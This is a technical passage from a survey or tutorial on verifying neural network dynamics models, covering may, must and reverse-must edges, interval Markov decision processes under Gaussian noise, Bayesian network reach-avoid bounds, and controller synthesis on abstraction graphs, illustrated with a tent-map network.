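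Inner approximations can show that an edge is certain, but they can't be used to remove edges. If a whole cell lies inside an inner approximation of the preimage of q′, every state in that cell moves to q′ at the next step.

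## What do guaranteed transitions add to possible ones?

When a property fails on a sound graph, the violating path may be spurious. To prove that the network itself violates the property, we need to know which edges real states take, and whether all of a cell's states take them or only some.

### May, must and reverse-must edges

- An edge from q to q′ is a may edge if at least one state in q moves to q′. Every edge of a sound graph is either a may edge or spurious.
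- It is a must edge if every state in q moves to q′.
- It is a reverse-must edge if every state in q′ has a predecessor in q, that is, a state in q that moves to it.
- A must transition can also lead into a set of cells. Every state in q then moves to some cell in the set, but not necessarily the same one.

*A Theory of Predicate-Complete Test Coverage and Generation* (Ball, 2004) introduced reverse-must edges to find out which parts of a program tests can reach. *Abstraction for Falsification* (Ball, Kupferman and Yorsh, 2005) gives the example of the statement x := x − 3 and a cell containing all whole numbers above 6. The cell's self-loop is a reverse-must edge, because the statement produces every number y in the cell from y + 3, which is also in the cell. It is not a must edge, because the statement takes 7, 8 and 9 out of the cell.

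The self-loop on cell A of the tent network works the same way. Half of the states in A leave it, but every state y in A has the predecessor y/2, which is also in A.

| Edge | States that take it | Part of the target reached | Must | Reverse-must |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → A | [0, 1/6) | all | no | yes |
| A → B | [1/6, 1/3) | all | no | yes |
| B → C | all of B | all | yes | yes |
| C → A | (5/6, 1] | all | no | yes |
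| C → B | (2/3, 5/6] | all | no | yes |
| C → C | only 2/3 | only 2/3 | no | no |

A has no must edge, but it has a must transition into the set {A, B}.

### Certifying an edge

Evaluating the model at a single state can prove a may edge, provided that the next state lies inside the target cell by more than the rounding error. For example, 0.1 moves to 0.2, and both are in A, which proves the self-loop on A. Proving the self-loop on C requires exact fractions, because 2/3 is the only state in C that stays in C.

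An enclosure of f(q) that lies inside q′ proves a must edge from q to q′. An inner approximation of the preimage of q′ also proves it if the approximation contains q. α-CROWN encloses f(B) in [2/3, 1], which is exactly C, so B → C is a must edge. Plain CROWN's enclosure, [2/3, 4/3], is too loose to prove this. Outward rounding would also break the proof, because the image fills C completely. If we move the cell boundaries to 0.34 and 0.66 and extend the domain slightly beyond 1, the image of B becomes [0.68, 1], which lies strictly inside C.

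An enclosure can't prove a reverse-must edge, because it may contain states that the network never reaches. A standard verifier query doesn't help either, because it searches for one state x in q that breaks a condition, and here a counterexample would be a state in q′ that no x in q reaches. With one state variable, continuity gives a simple proof. The network maps 0 to 0 and 0.2 to 0.4, so it takes every value from 0 to 0.4 on [0, 0.2], including all of A.

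With more variables, we can use the activation regions. In a region where the network is Cx + d and the matrix C is invertible, a next state y comes from C⁻¹(y − d). We bound this over all y in q′, and if the resulting box lies inside both q and the region, the edge from q to q′ is reverse-must. For the edge from cell C to cell A, y comes from 1 − y/2, which is between 5/6 and 1 and therefore in cell C. If the matrix C is not invertible, the network maps the region to a lower-dimensional set, which can't fill a cell.

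### True, false and unknown

Graphs with separate may and must edges are called modal transition systems. Larsen and Thomsen introduced them in *A modal process logic* (1988) to specify concurrent processes. An implementation has to include the must edges and can include or omit the other may edges. *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics* (Bruns and Godefroid, 1999) added a third truth value, "unknown", for state labels. Huth, Jagadeesan and Schmidt combined the two ideas in 2001.

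In *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification*, Godefroid explains how a model checker evaluates such a graph. The statement "p holds at the next step" is true at a cell if p is true at every successor, including spurious ones. It is false if a must edge leads from the cell to one where p is false. Otherwise it is unknown.

These rules are weaker than they need to be for a neural dynamics model. Every state in A violates "the next state is in C", but the verdict is unknown because A has no must edge. Adding the must transition into {A, B} would make the verdict false. For programs, *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* notes that constructing such transitions in advance takes an exponential number of calls to a theorem prover. For a network without inputs or noise, constructing them requires no extra computation, because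 each state has exactly one next state and so every cell has a must transition into the set of its successors in the sound graph.

Must edges therefore add nothing to the sound graph of such a network. An ordinary model checker can already reach a "no" verdict on that graph by checking the negated property. Must edges become informative when a state can have several next states, for example because the model has an input. A must edge from q to q′ then means that every state in q has at least one next state in q′. The condition for the must-reachable sets in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* is stronger, because all next states have to be in the target.

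Three-valued checking takes about as long as ordinary checking. *Generalized Model Checking*, by Bruns and Godefroid, reduces it to two ordinary runs, one that treats unknown labels as false and one that treats them as true. Godefroid's tutorial extends this to modal transition systems by using may edges in the first run and must edges in the second. As written, the extension fails for properties that require some next state to satisfy p, because a spurious may edge could make the first run succeed. For these properties, the first run needs to use must edges and the second needs to use may edges. *Abstract Model Repair* (2015) assigns the edges this way, with may edges for claims about all paths and must edges for claims that a path exists.

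Reverse-must edges add information even for a network without inputs. Ball and colleagues use them to divide "unknown" into finer verdicts: true for at least one state in the cell, false for at least one, or both. For the property "the next state is in B", the edges from cell A to itself and to B show that the property is true for some states in A and false for others. No tighter verifier could make the verdict for A a plain "yes" or "no", so A has to be split. These verdicts don't always combine, because p and r may each be true for some state in a cell without both being true for the same state.

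### Labels that may or must hold

A cell that lies partly inside an obstacle has an unknown label. Peper and colleagues therefore apply the distinction between possible and guaranteed to labels as well. A cell may satisfy a predicate p if at least one of its states does, and it must satisfy p if all of them do. To translate an LTL formula to the graph, they first rewrite it so that ¬ applies only to predicates. They then replace p by "the cell must satisfy p" and ¬p by the negation of "the cell may satisfy p". All other operators stay the same.

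For reach-avoid, ¬U 𝒰 G, these rules give the usual conservative labels for goals and obstacles. Using "must" for both predicates would be unsound. For example, if the tent network has an obstacle at [0.6, 0.7], no cell lies wholly inside it, so the graph would appear to prove that every trajectory avoids the obstacle, even though 0.3 moves to 0.6, which is inside it.

Applying the same rules to the negated formula can prove a violation. Reach-avoid certainly fails from a cell if every path from it either never meets a cell that touches the goal or enters a cell wholly inside U before it does. This works even when the cells don't line up exactly with the goals and obstacles.

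The translation loses some true statements. For example, "the state is in G or not in G" is true everywhere, but its translation is false on a cell that lies partly in G. Generalized model checking avoids this by checking whether any complete system that fits the abstraction could satisfy the formula. For LTL, this is 2EXPTIME-complete, while ordinary and three-valued checking are PSPACE-complete, a much lower complexity class. Cutting the cells along the boundary of G is usually simpler.

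### Chains that guarantee a trajectory

Must edges can be chained. If every state in q moves to q′ and every state in q′ moves to q″, then every trajectory that starts in q follows both edges.

A must edge followed by a may edge can still be a spurious path. For example, a network might move every state 0.3 to the right, with the state space divided into the cells [0, 0.2), [0.2, 1.2) and [1.2, 1.5). The edge from the first cell to the second is a must edge. The edge from the second to the third is a may edge, and even a reverse-must edge. But states from the first cell land in [0.3, 0.5), and only states in [0.9, 1.2) move to the third cell at the next step, so no trajectory visits the three cells in three consecutive steps.

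Reverse-must edges, followed by one may edge and then by must edges, always correspond to a real trajectory. Bride, Julliand and Masson (2015), in *Tri-Modal Under-Approximation for Test Generation*, state this result and credit it to Ball. (Ball and colleagues state it without the may edge in the middle.) The proof starts at the may edge:

1. Choose a state x that takes the may edge.
2. The edge before it is reverse-must, so x has a predecessor in the previous cell. That state has a predecessor in the cell before, and so on back to the start of the path.
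3. The next state f(x) lies in a cell whose must edge every state takes, so the trajectory also follows the rest of the path.

In the tent graph, this covers every finite path that avoids the self-loop on C, because all the other edges are reverse-must. Simulation could easily miss such paths, since only about one in a million states of A follows the self-loop on A 20 times in a row. The path C, C, A has a may edge followed by a reverse-must edge, which is the wrong order, and the path is spurious.

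The trajectory may start anywhere in the first cell. If only part of that cell belongs to the initial states, the chain doesn't prove that the system can follow the path from a permitted start. Bride and colleagues therefore explore the first few steps from the exact initial set and look for chains that begin in the states those steps reach.

Disproving that every trajectory eventually reaches a goal requires an infinite trajectory that avoids it. A cycle of must edges outside the goal guarantees that one exists. Ball and colleagues also accept a cycle of reverse-must edges, but this can fail when there are infinitely many states. If we remove 0 from cell A, for example, the self-loop on (0, 1/3) is still reverse-must, because y/2 is in the cell whenever y is. But the network doubles the state at each step, so every trajectory eventually leaves the cell. For a continuous network, a cycle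 of reverse-must edges is enough if the cells are closed and bounded.

### Why guaranteed edges are scarce

A must edge requires the whole image to fit inside one cell. Suppose again that the image is Lη wide and randomly placed on the grid, with an enclosure gap of δ on each side. The verifier can then prove a must edge with probability (1 − L − 2δ/η)ⁿ in n dimensions, or never if the expression in brackets is negative. A reverse-must edge requires the image to cover a whole cell, so there are on average (L − 1)ⁿ of them per cell if L is at least 1. These are the averages in two dimensions with exact images:

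| L | Must edges per cell | Reverse-must edges per cell | All edges per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 4.41 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Must and reverse-must edges are both rare when L is close to 1, as it usually is in models with short time steps. There are usually none of either kind when the network shrinks cells in one direction and stretches them in another, as happens near the upright position of a pendulum. The tent network has a must edge only because it folds B in half, and it has many reverse-must edges because the images line up with the grid.

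A finer grid doesn't raise the average number of must edges, since η appears in the formula only through δ/η. If the enclosures include a fixed margin ε for model error, a finer grid lowers the average. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, must edges disappear once the cells are 0.04 wide or less. Larger target cells raise the average, and so do edges that span several steps of a contracting network. With L = 0.9, ten steps shrink a cell to 0.35 of its width, which raises the average from 0.01 to 0.42 if the enclosures stay exact.

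Peper and colleagues use "must" only for labels, and their graphs have no separate must edges. In Yang and colleagues' handwriting graph, a starting cell has a single successor, and the edge between them would be a must edge if the graph were sound. Must edges can be scarce in software too. In a QuickSort routine that Ball and colleagues analyse, only one edge is both must and reverse-must, and all the others are only may edges.

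### Checking one path at a time

Ball and colleagues get around this scarcity by recording which states each edge applies to. For a given path, they compute two sets in each cell: the states a trajectory can reach by following the path from its start, and the states from which a trajectory can follow the rest of the path. The path is real exactly when the two sets overlap, and checking any one cell is enough. For C, C, A, the forward set in the second cell is {2/3} and the backward set is (5/6, 1], so the path is spurious. In the QuickSort example, this method shows that every cell is reachable.

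For a network, enclosures of the two sets can prove a path spurious if they don't overlap. If they overlap, proving the path real requires inner approximations or an evaluated trajectory.

Peper and colleagues test counterexamples with forward sets only and split a cell where the path is spurious. This was slow in their experiments. For mountain car, box enclosures and repeated splitting turned 400 cells into about 6,500 in 77 minutes and raised the share of safe cells verified from 8% to 43%. The uniform 100 × 100 grid, built in under a second, reached 84%. For the unicycle, the share fell from 9.4% to 4.5%. The measure counts cells regardless of size, so splitting a cell into many undecided parts can lower it even if the verified region hasn't shrunk.

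## How are transition probabilities bounded when the model is noisy?

Many learned models predict a mean and add noise to it, x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + v(k), where v(k) is usually Gaussian. A Gaussian gives every region some probability, so every cell can reach every other cell and no edge is a must edge. A graph of possible transitions is then uninformative unless its edges carry probabilities.

Noise also limits which properties can hold. From any state in a bounded domain, the probability of leaving at the next step is at least some fixed positive number, so every trajectory eventually leaves with probability 1. Safety questions therefore need a finite horizon. Adams and colleagues write their specifications in LTLf, a version of linear temporal logic for finite sequences.

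### Probability intervals

The probability of a transition depends on where in the cell the state is. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the tent network. The next state from x in B then has mean f(x), and these means fill C = [2/3, 1]. If the mean is 5/6, the centre of C, the next state lands in C with probability 0.90. If the mean is 2/3 or 1, half of the distribution lies beyond that edge of C and the probability is 0.50. The edge from B to C therefore gets the interval [0.50, 0.90].

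An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) consists of finitely many cells, a finite set of actions, and such an interval for every cell, action and target cell. The lower bounds for one cell and action add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, so at least one probability distribution fits between them. The tent network has no input, so it has only one action. With exact images, its intervals are as follows, where 0 stands for anything below 0.000001:

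| From | To A | To B | To C | To "outside" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0004–0.90 | 0.0004–0.90 | 0–0.50 | 0–0.50 |
| B | 0–0.0004 | 0.0004–0.50 | 0.50–0.90 | 0.0004–0.50 |
| C | 0.0004–0.90 | 0.0004–0.90 | 0–0.50 | 0–0.50 |

Closed boxes are no longer a problem, because under Gaussian noise the next state lands on a cell boundary with probability zero. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the IMDP reduces to an ordinary graph. An edge gets the interval [1, 1] if the image of its source cell lies strictly inside the target cell, and [0, 1] if the image lies partly inside and partly outside.

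### Robust value iteration

To obtain a guarantee, we assume that an adversary picks the worst distribution that fits the intervals, and may pick a new one at every step. For a reach-avoid property, let V₀(q) be 1 if q is a goal cell and 0 otherwise. Then compute

V(k+1)(q) = max over actions a of min over distributions p of Σ p(q′)·V(k)(q′),

while goal cells keep the value 1 and unsafe cells and "outside" keep the value 0. After k rounds, V(k)(q) is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely within k steps from any state in q. The maximising actions form the controller. To find an upper bound for that controller, we fix its actions and replace the minimum by a maximum.

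The minimum is easy to compute. The adversary first gives every target its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the target with the lowest value until that target reaches its upper bound, then to the next lowest, until none remains.

If C is the goal and the system starts in B, the probability of reaching C in one step is between 0.50 and 0.90. For two steps, the lower bounds on the transitions from B add up to about 0.50, which leaves about 0.50 to distribute. The adversary assigns nearly all of it to leaving the domain, so the lower bound stays at 0.50. The most favourable distribution puts 0.90 on C and almost all the rest on B, from which the probability of reaching C is again up to 0.90, so the upper bound rises to 0.99. The lower bound is accurate here because the state 1/2 has a next mean of 1, so the system leaves the domain from that state half the time.

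### From the network to the intervals

Adams and colleagues construct an IMDP from a neural dynamics model with Gaussian noise in these steps:

1. Rotate and scale the state space so that the noise has standard deviation 1 along every axis and is independent across axes. Divide the transformed domain into boxes.
2. Compute linear bounds on the network for each cell and action.
3. Use them to enclose the image, which now contains the possible means of the next state.
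4. Find the means in the enclosure that make each target cell most and least likely.
5. Solve the IMDP by robust value iteration.
6. Split the cells with the highest uncertainty score and repeat.

Step 1 makes step 4 simple. If the target cell runs from lᵢ to uᵢ along axis i and the mean is m, the next state lands in the cell with probability

∏ [Φ(uᵢ − mᵢ) − Φ(lᵢ − mᵢ)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Each factor is largest when mᵢ is at the centre of the cell and falls as mᵢ moves away. For a box enclosure, the upper bound therefore comes from the mean closest to the target's centre along every axis, and the lower bound from the farthest one. For an enclosure with slanted faces, the upper bound is a convex optimisation problem, and the lower bound is at one of the corners. The probability of leaving the domain is 1 minus the probability of staying,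 so its lower bound comes from the largest probability of staying, and its upper bound from the smallest.

After the rotation, an obstacle that was a box in the original coordinates is usually tilted, so more cells lie across its edge and need conservative labels.

The score in step 6 measures how far apart a cell's upper and lower bounds are. (The published formula subtracts the upper bound from the lower one, which would rank the cells in reverse, so it must be a misprint.)

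When the noisy model starts from any state in a cell q and follows the controller found on the IMDP, its probability of satisfying the specification is guaranteed to lie between the two bounds computed for q. This guarantee applies to the learned model and assumes the noise distribution is known.

A loose enclosure weakens the guarantees more here than one spurious edge does in an ordinary graph. CROWN with slope 0 or 1 encloses the means from B in [2/3, 4/3] instead of [2/3, 1]. The farthest mean from C is then 4/3, and the lower bound on reaching C drops from 0.50 to 0.0004. The upper bound on leaving the domain rises from 0.50 to 0.9996, so the guaranteed probability of staying in the domain after one step from B is only 0.0004.

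In the 2022 case studies, a car model with four layers of 50 neurons needed about 10,000 cells and took 36 minutes. A five-dimensional system with five layers of 100 neurons needed about 15,000 cells and took two hours. A uniform grid of 15,000 cells in five dimensions would have fewer than seven cells along each coordinate, so even the refined partition is coarse. Since any cell can reach any other, 15,000 cells can also require up to 225 million probability intervals for each action.

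### Why lower bounds fade

The lower bounds on the transitions from a cell add up to less than 1, and the adversary can distribute the remainder r. If g(k) is the largest gap between the upper and lower bounds after k steps, then for a fixed controller

g(k+1) ≤ (1 − r)·g(k) + r.

The share 1 − r of the probability goes to the same targets in both calculations, so it only carries over the gap from the previous step. The remaining share r can go to the best target in one calculation and the worst in the other. If goals and obstacles line up with the cells, the initial gap g(0) is zero and the gap after k steps is at most 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

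The remainder depends on the width of the enclosure compared with the noise. In one dimension, two Gaussians whose means are Lη + 2δ apart differ by about 0.4·(Lη + 2δ)/σ of their probability, where σ is the standard deviation, and r is at most that. With n independent coordinates, 1 − r is the product of the shares for the separate coordinates, so ten steps in four dimensions count as much as 40 steps in one. With L = 1 and exact enclosures, the limits on the gap are:

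| Cell width | 1 variable, 10 steps | 1 variable, 50 steps | 4 variables, 10 steps | 4 variables, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ/10 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| σ/100 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

These are worst cases, and the actual gap can be much smaller. Smaller cells narrow the gap, but shrinking them from σ/10 to σ/100 in four dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 10,000 and the number of intervals by 100 million. A fixed margin ε for model error also keeps r above a minimum, however small the cells are. Models with very little noise are the hardest to bound tightly, because σ is in the denominator.

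In the tent network, the lower bound halves at every step, because the adversary can send half of the probability outside from any of the three cells. The guaranteed probability of staying in [0, 1] for ten steps is therefore 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, while the upper bound is close to 1. Only states near 0, 1/2 and 1 actually have a high chance of leaving. For states spread evenly over the domain, the average chance of leaving at the next step is about 8%, and roughly half of the trajectories from such states should still be inside after ten steps. The lower bound is much lower because the adversary can place the state at the worst point of its cell at every step, using the same loss of position that causes spurious paths.

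The gap need not keep growing for reach-avoid properties, because a trajectory's outcome is decided once it reaches the goal or an obstacle. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2025) measured the gap on a two-dimensional car-parking task with known linear dynamics. With 2,500 cells, the mean gap rose with the horizon and then fell, to 0.02 at 100 steps. SySCoRe, a tool that assigns each edge a single probability and accounts for the error separately, had a mean gap of 0.27 with the same number of cells, though it used far less memory.

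### Product-form intervals

Mathiesen and colleagues reduce the memory an IMDP needs when the noise is independent across axes. The probability of reaching a cell is then the product of one probability per coordinate, so they store intervals only for the coordinate probabilities. For N cells in n dimensions, an ordinary IMDP stores 2N² numbers per action, while the product form stores 2n·N^(1+1/n). On a 100 × 100 grid, this reduces the count from 200 million to 4 million per action.

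The product form also gives the adversary less freedom. For example, if each coordinate is split into two halves, the next state might fall in the first half with probability between 0.4 and 0.5 in one coordinate and between 0.6 and 0.8 in the other. It can fall in both first halves with probability 0.4 only if these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, so the other three combinations must have probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. If we multiply the intervals first and store only the results, the adversary can keep the 0.4 but choose 0.08, 0.3 and 0.22 for the other three, which no pair of coordinate distributions can produce.

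Finding the exact worst case over products is difficult, so the method minimises over one coordinate at a time. The result may be lower than the true minimum, but Mathiesen and colleagues prove that it is always at least as tight as the bound from the multiplied intervals. They run the iteration with IntervalMDP.jl, their package for parallel value iteration in the Julia language. General model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can also solve ordinary IMDPs.

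In the comparison with the 2022 method, all systems had a horizon of ten steps and each pair of results used the same grid. The table gives the mean lower bound over all cells that are neither goals nor obstacles.

| System | Variables | 2022 method: lower bound | 2022 method: memory | Product form: lower bound | Product form: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | 2 | 0.213 | 138 MB | 0.269 | 19 MB |
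| Building temperature control | 4 | 0.090 | 105 MB | 0.263 | 3 MB |
| Neural cart-pole model | 4 | 0.000 | 1,591 MB | 0.004 | 611 MB |
| Linear system | 6 | out of memory | about 1.1 TB needed | 0.958 | 237 MB |

Only the third row is for a neural dynamics model. Its 192,000 cells took 4 minutes to abstract instead of almost 12 hours, although solving the IMDP took 9 minutes instead of 4 seconds. The lower bound improved by 0.41 for one cell, but the average lower bound of 0.004 is still useless as a safety guarantee. The mean gap between the bounds was slightly wider, 0.76 against 0.72, probably because each method chose its own controller and the upper bounds refer to different controllers. The 6-D system shows that dimension alone isn't the obstacle, but it has linear dynamics and no neural network to enclose.

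### Bounds on groups of cells

Intervals on single cells also discard information about groups of cells. In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) give an example in which the noise falls into one of five equally likely regions, and each region sends the state into one of two neighbouring cells. The fifth region always leads to cell 5 or cell 6, so together they have a probability of at least 1/5. But that region isn't certain to lead to either cell in particular, so each has a lower bound of zero, and the adversary can assign zero probability to both.

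Their alternative, a set-valued MDP, stores the probability of each noise region and the cells that the state may reach from it. The adversary can only choose a cell within each group. The lower bound becomes

Σ P(c)·min V(q′),

where the sum runs over the noise regions c and the minimum over the cells that c can lead to. They prove that this is never looser than using intervals, for the same cells and noise regions. On a three-dimensional unicycle with known dynamics and 27,001 cells, the averages over 100 random starting cells were:

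| Noise regions | IMDP: lower bound | IMDP: simulated | Set-valued: lower bound | Set-valued: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.048 | 0.866 | 0.411 | 0.913 |
| 65 | 0.243 | 0.874 | 0.605 | 0.910 |
| 101 | 0.479 | 0.880 | 0.707 | 0.909 |

Much of the gap between 0.048 and 0.866 therefore comes from how the abstraction represents the probabilities. Some of it comes from dividing the noise coarsely, since both methods improve with more regions. The 2022 method avoids the error from dividing the noise by using a Gaussian formula.

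The method should also apply to neural dynamics models with additive noise. The set reached from a cell under one noise region is the enclosure of the network's output plus that region, so adding noise regions requires no extra verifier calls.

### When the weights are uncertain too

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. After training, this distribution (the posterior) is wide where the data leave the dynamics uncertain. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, compute lower bounds for such models without constructing an IMDP. They divide the state space into cells and work backward from the goal. For each cell and time step, they do the following:

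1. Choose a threshold v, based on the bounds that nearby cells have at the next step.
2. Sample weights from the posterior and widen each sample into a small box of weights.
3. Pass the cell and the weight box through the network by interval propagation, and add a margin that covers 99% of the noise in each coordinate.
4. Accept the weight box if every cell the result touches has a bound of at least v.
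5. Multiply v by the posterior probability of all the accepted boxes and by 0.99ⁿ for the noise.

Any outcome the method cannot certify counts as failure, so the bound shrinks with each step. In four dimensions, the noise factor alone reduces the bound by about 4% per step, so a state that needs 20 steps to reach the goal can't have a bound above 0.45.

The method was tested on a point mass that has to steer around obstacles, using two position variables, two speed variables and a network of 50 hidden neurons. Certifying 50 steps took 6 hours on 90 processor cores. For controllers trained in the ordinary way, the average lower bounds on the probability of success were 0.19 to 0.21 across the three obstacle layouts, while 79–82% of simulated trajectories succeeded. Controllers chosen to maximise the bound reached 0.60 to 0.79, and 94–100% of their simulated trajectories succeeded. The bounds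 are averages over the whole state space, so they aren't directly comparable with the simulated success rates.

Deeper networks gave looser bounds. The average bound fell from 0.81 with one layer of 12 neurons to 0.62 with three layers. Sampling more weights raised the three-layer average to 0.87 but took 1.5 times as long to compute, so the bounds were looser largely because the samples had covered too little of the posterior.

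A higher bound doesn't always mean a safer system. For one ordinary controller, the average bound was 0.40 with variational inference, a faster way to approximate the posterior, and 0.21 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more faithful sampling method. Wicker and colleagues note that variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty, and an overconfident model is easier to certify.

The analysis also redraws the weights at every step, although a physical system's dynamics don't change this way. If the model overestimates a robot's braking, it does so at every step and the errors add up, whereas errors from redrawn weights partly cancel. The bound holds for the process with redrawn weights, but may be too optimistic for a system with fixed, unknown dynamics.

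### Intervals learned from data

Several recent methods estimate the intervals from recorded transitions. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) learns an IMDP from triples of state, input and next state, without separate measurements of the noise. The tool *DARSY* (2026) does the same and can add a second layer of intervals for groups of cells. For linear systems, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the known dynamics to determine which transitions exist, and needs samples only to estimate their probabilities.

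Such intervals hold with a stated confidence, and sampling error adds to their width. For example, suppose a million intervals must all be correct with 99% confidence, and each is estimated from 10,000 samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, then gives a margin of about 0.03 on either side. This margin is large when a cell has hundreds of possible successors, each with a probability below 0.01.

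The confidence doesn't decline with the horizon, because intervals that are correct for one step are correct for every step. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) makes this point about its own intervals. The gap between the upper and lower bounds on the property can still widen as the horizon grows, since the adversary can exploit the width of an interval each time a path takes that transition.

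## How is a controller synthesised from the abstraction?

If the model has an input u, the graph can also help find a controller. Verification used one image per cell to cover all allowed inputs at once, but control needs a separate image f(q, u) and list of successors Post(q, u) for each cell q and input u.

Finding a controller then means winning a game on the graph. At each step the controller picks an input, and an opponent picks one of the successors listed for it. The opponent stands for what the controller can't see. For example, take the system x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + u(k), where f is the tent network and u is 0 or 1/3. With u = 0, a state in A may stay in A or move to B, and a controller that sees only the cell has to be ready for both. (If the model is noisy, the opponent picks a probability distribution, as in robust value iteration.)

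### Why simulation is not enough

A graph can contain every trajectory and still produce a controller that fails. Suppose a graph lists C as the only successor of A under u = 0, and A, B and C as its successors under u = 1/3. Together the two lists cover every transition from A, so the simulation relation still holds and a safety proof on this graph would be valid. But a controller synthesised from the graph to reach C would apply u = 0 in A. No state in A reaches C in one step under that input, and the state 0 stays at 0 forever.

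Simulation starts from the transitions of the network and requires the graph to match them. Control needs a condition that starts from the inputs the graph offers. In an alternating simulation relation, whenever a state x is related to a cell q:

- for every input v that the graph offers at q,
- the model has an input u at x such that,
- whatever next state x′ follows, some cell in Post(q, v) is related to x′.

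*Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (2024) explains that any controller for the graph can then be turned into one for the original system. The misleading graph fails the test because neither input moves state 0 into C.

The input u may depend on the exact state. For example, the graph could have an input "go to B" in A, with B as its only successor. The controller can carry this out by applying 1/3 if x is below 1/6 and 0 otherwise, but it has to measure x. If cells overlap, the controller may also need memory to keep track of the current cell in the graph, because the next state can lie in two cells when the graph lists only one of them as a successor.

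Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, introduced a stricter relation that avoids both complications. In a feedback refinement relation, whenever x is related to q:

- the model can use every input that the graph offers at q, and
- after any of these inputs u, every cell related to the next state is in Post(q, u).

The controller then only has to look up the current cell and apply the input stored for it. Reissig and colleagues also prove the converse, that if every controller for the graph can be connected to the original system in this way without producing new behaviour, the relation must be a feedback refinement relation.

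For a partition, the second condition is the soundness condition from verification, applied to each input separately. One enclosure for each cell and input pair is therefore enough to satisfy it.

The simple controller's drawback is that it must apply the same input everywhere in a cell. *Memoryless concretization relation* (2024) proposes a relation between feedback refinement and alternating simulation that lets the input vary within a cell but still requires no memory. When the cells form a partition, it coincides with alternating simulation, so it allows abstract inputs such as "go to B".

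### Working backward from the goal

For a reach-avoid property, an algorithm can solve the game by collecting the cells from which the controller can force a win:

1. Mark all goal cells as winning.
2. For every other cell, except unsafe cells and "outside", look for an input under which all successors are already winning. If there is one, store it and mark the cell as winning at the end of the round.
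3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds no new cells.

If W(k) is the set of winning cells after k rounds, step 2 computes

W(k+1) = W(k) ∪ {q : q is safe and some u has Post(q, u) ⊆ W(k)}.

A cell that joins the winning set in round k has an input that leads only to cells that joined earlier, so the state reaches the goal within k steps. There are finitely many cells, so the algorithm always stops. It takes time proportional to the number of edges if it keeps a count, for each cell and input, of the successors that are not yet winning.

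An input cannot make a cell winning if the cell has a self-loop under that input, because the cell would already have to be winning. Otherwise, surplus edges do less harm than in verification, because the controller can avoid an input whose successors are not all winning if another input works.

The table shows the game for the tent network with C as the goal. The last two columns use the CROWN enclosures with slope 0 or 1, which extend beyond the image of B.

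| Cell | Input | Exact image | Successors | CROWN enclosure | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | [0, 2/3) | A, B | [0, 2/3] | A, B, C |
| A | 1/3 | [1/3, 1) | B, C | [1/3, 1] | B, C |
| B | 0 | [2/3, 1] | C | [2/3, 4/3] | C, outside |
| B | 1/3 | [1, 4/3] | C, outside | [1, 5/3] | C, outside |

With exact images, the first round adds B to the winning set, because u = 0 leads from B only to C. A can't be added yet, because u = 1/3 may lead from A to B. In the second round B is in the set, so A is added with u = 1/3. The controller therefore applies 1/3 in A and 0 in B, and the system reaches C within two steps from every state. From 0.1, for example, the state moves to about 0.53 and then to about 0.93.

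With the CROWN enclosures, either input may take the state from B to outside, so B is not winning. A is not winning either, because u = 1/3 may lead to B and u = 0 may leave the state in A. The algorithm therefore finds no controller, although the controller above works on the network.

Adding more inputs wouldn't help. The first cell added to the winning set must have an enclosure that fits inside C, but the enclosures of A and B are 2/3 wide and C is 1/3 wide. Splitting B at 1/2 helps because CROWN is exact on each half.

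Like the must edge from B to C, the controller found from exact images depends on rounding leaving the shifted cell boundaries 0.34 and 0.66 unchanged. If the domain also extends to 1.05 and the inputs are 0 and 0.35, the first cell moves into [0.35, 1.03), and both wins still hold even if every prediction is off by up to 0.01.

### What existing tools require

SCOTS puts a box around the next state of a cell's centre and uses a growth bound to set the box's half-widths. The growth bound is a function that takes the largest distance between two states in each coordinate and returns a limit on the distance between their next states under the same input.

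A growth bound can come from the neural dynamics model's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each state variable. If M contains an upper bound on the absolute value of each derivative, and a cell has half-widths r, then Mr is a valid growth bound. For a ReLU network, the Jacobian is a product of the layers' weight matrices and on/off matrices. The bound over a cell uses 1 for neurons that are always on, 0 for neurons that are always off, and the interval [0, 1] for unstable neurons.

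On cell B of the tent network, the derivative lies between −2 and 2, so M = 2. The centre 1/2 maps to 1, and the half-width grows from 1/6 to 1/3. The resulting box is [2/3, 4/3], the same as CROWN's, so the game again has no winning controller. The box fits B's image poorly because it is centred on the tent's peak value and extends equally above and below it. Computing M by multiplying the absolute values of the weights is simpler, but it gives M = 6 and the box [0, 2].

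Replacing the growth bound with bound propagation is usually better, though it may require changing the tool's source code. The game algorithm uses only the lists of successors, so any sound enclosure will do, and α-CROWN's enclosure of B is exact. Other tools are more flexible. ROCS already uses interval enclosures and refines its cells where necessary, so interval propagation through a network suits it well. Dionysos, a Julia package, offers several ways to enclose the next states. pFaces distributes the work over many processors, which helps because the computations for different cells and inputs are independent.

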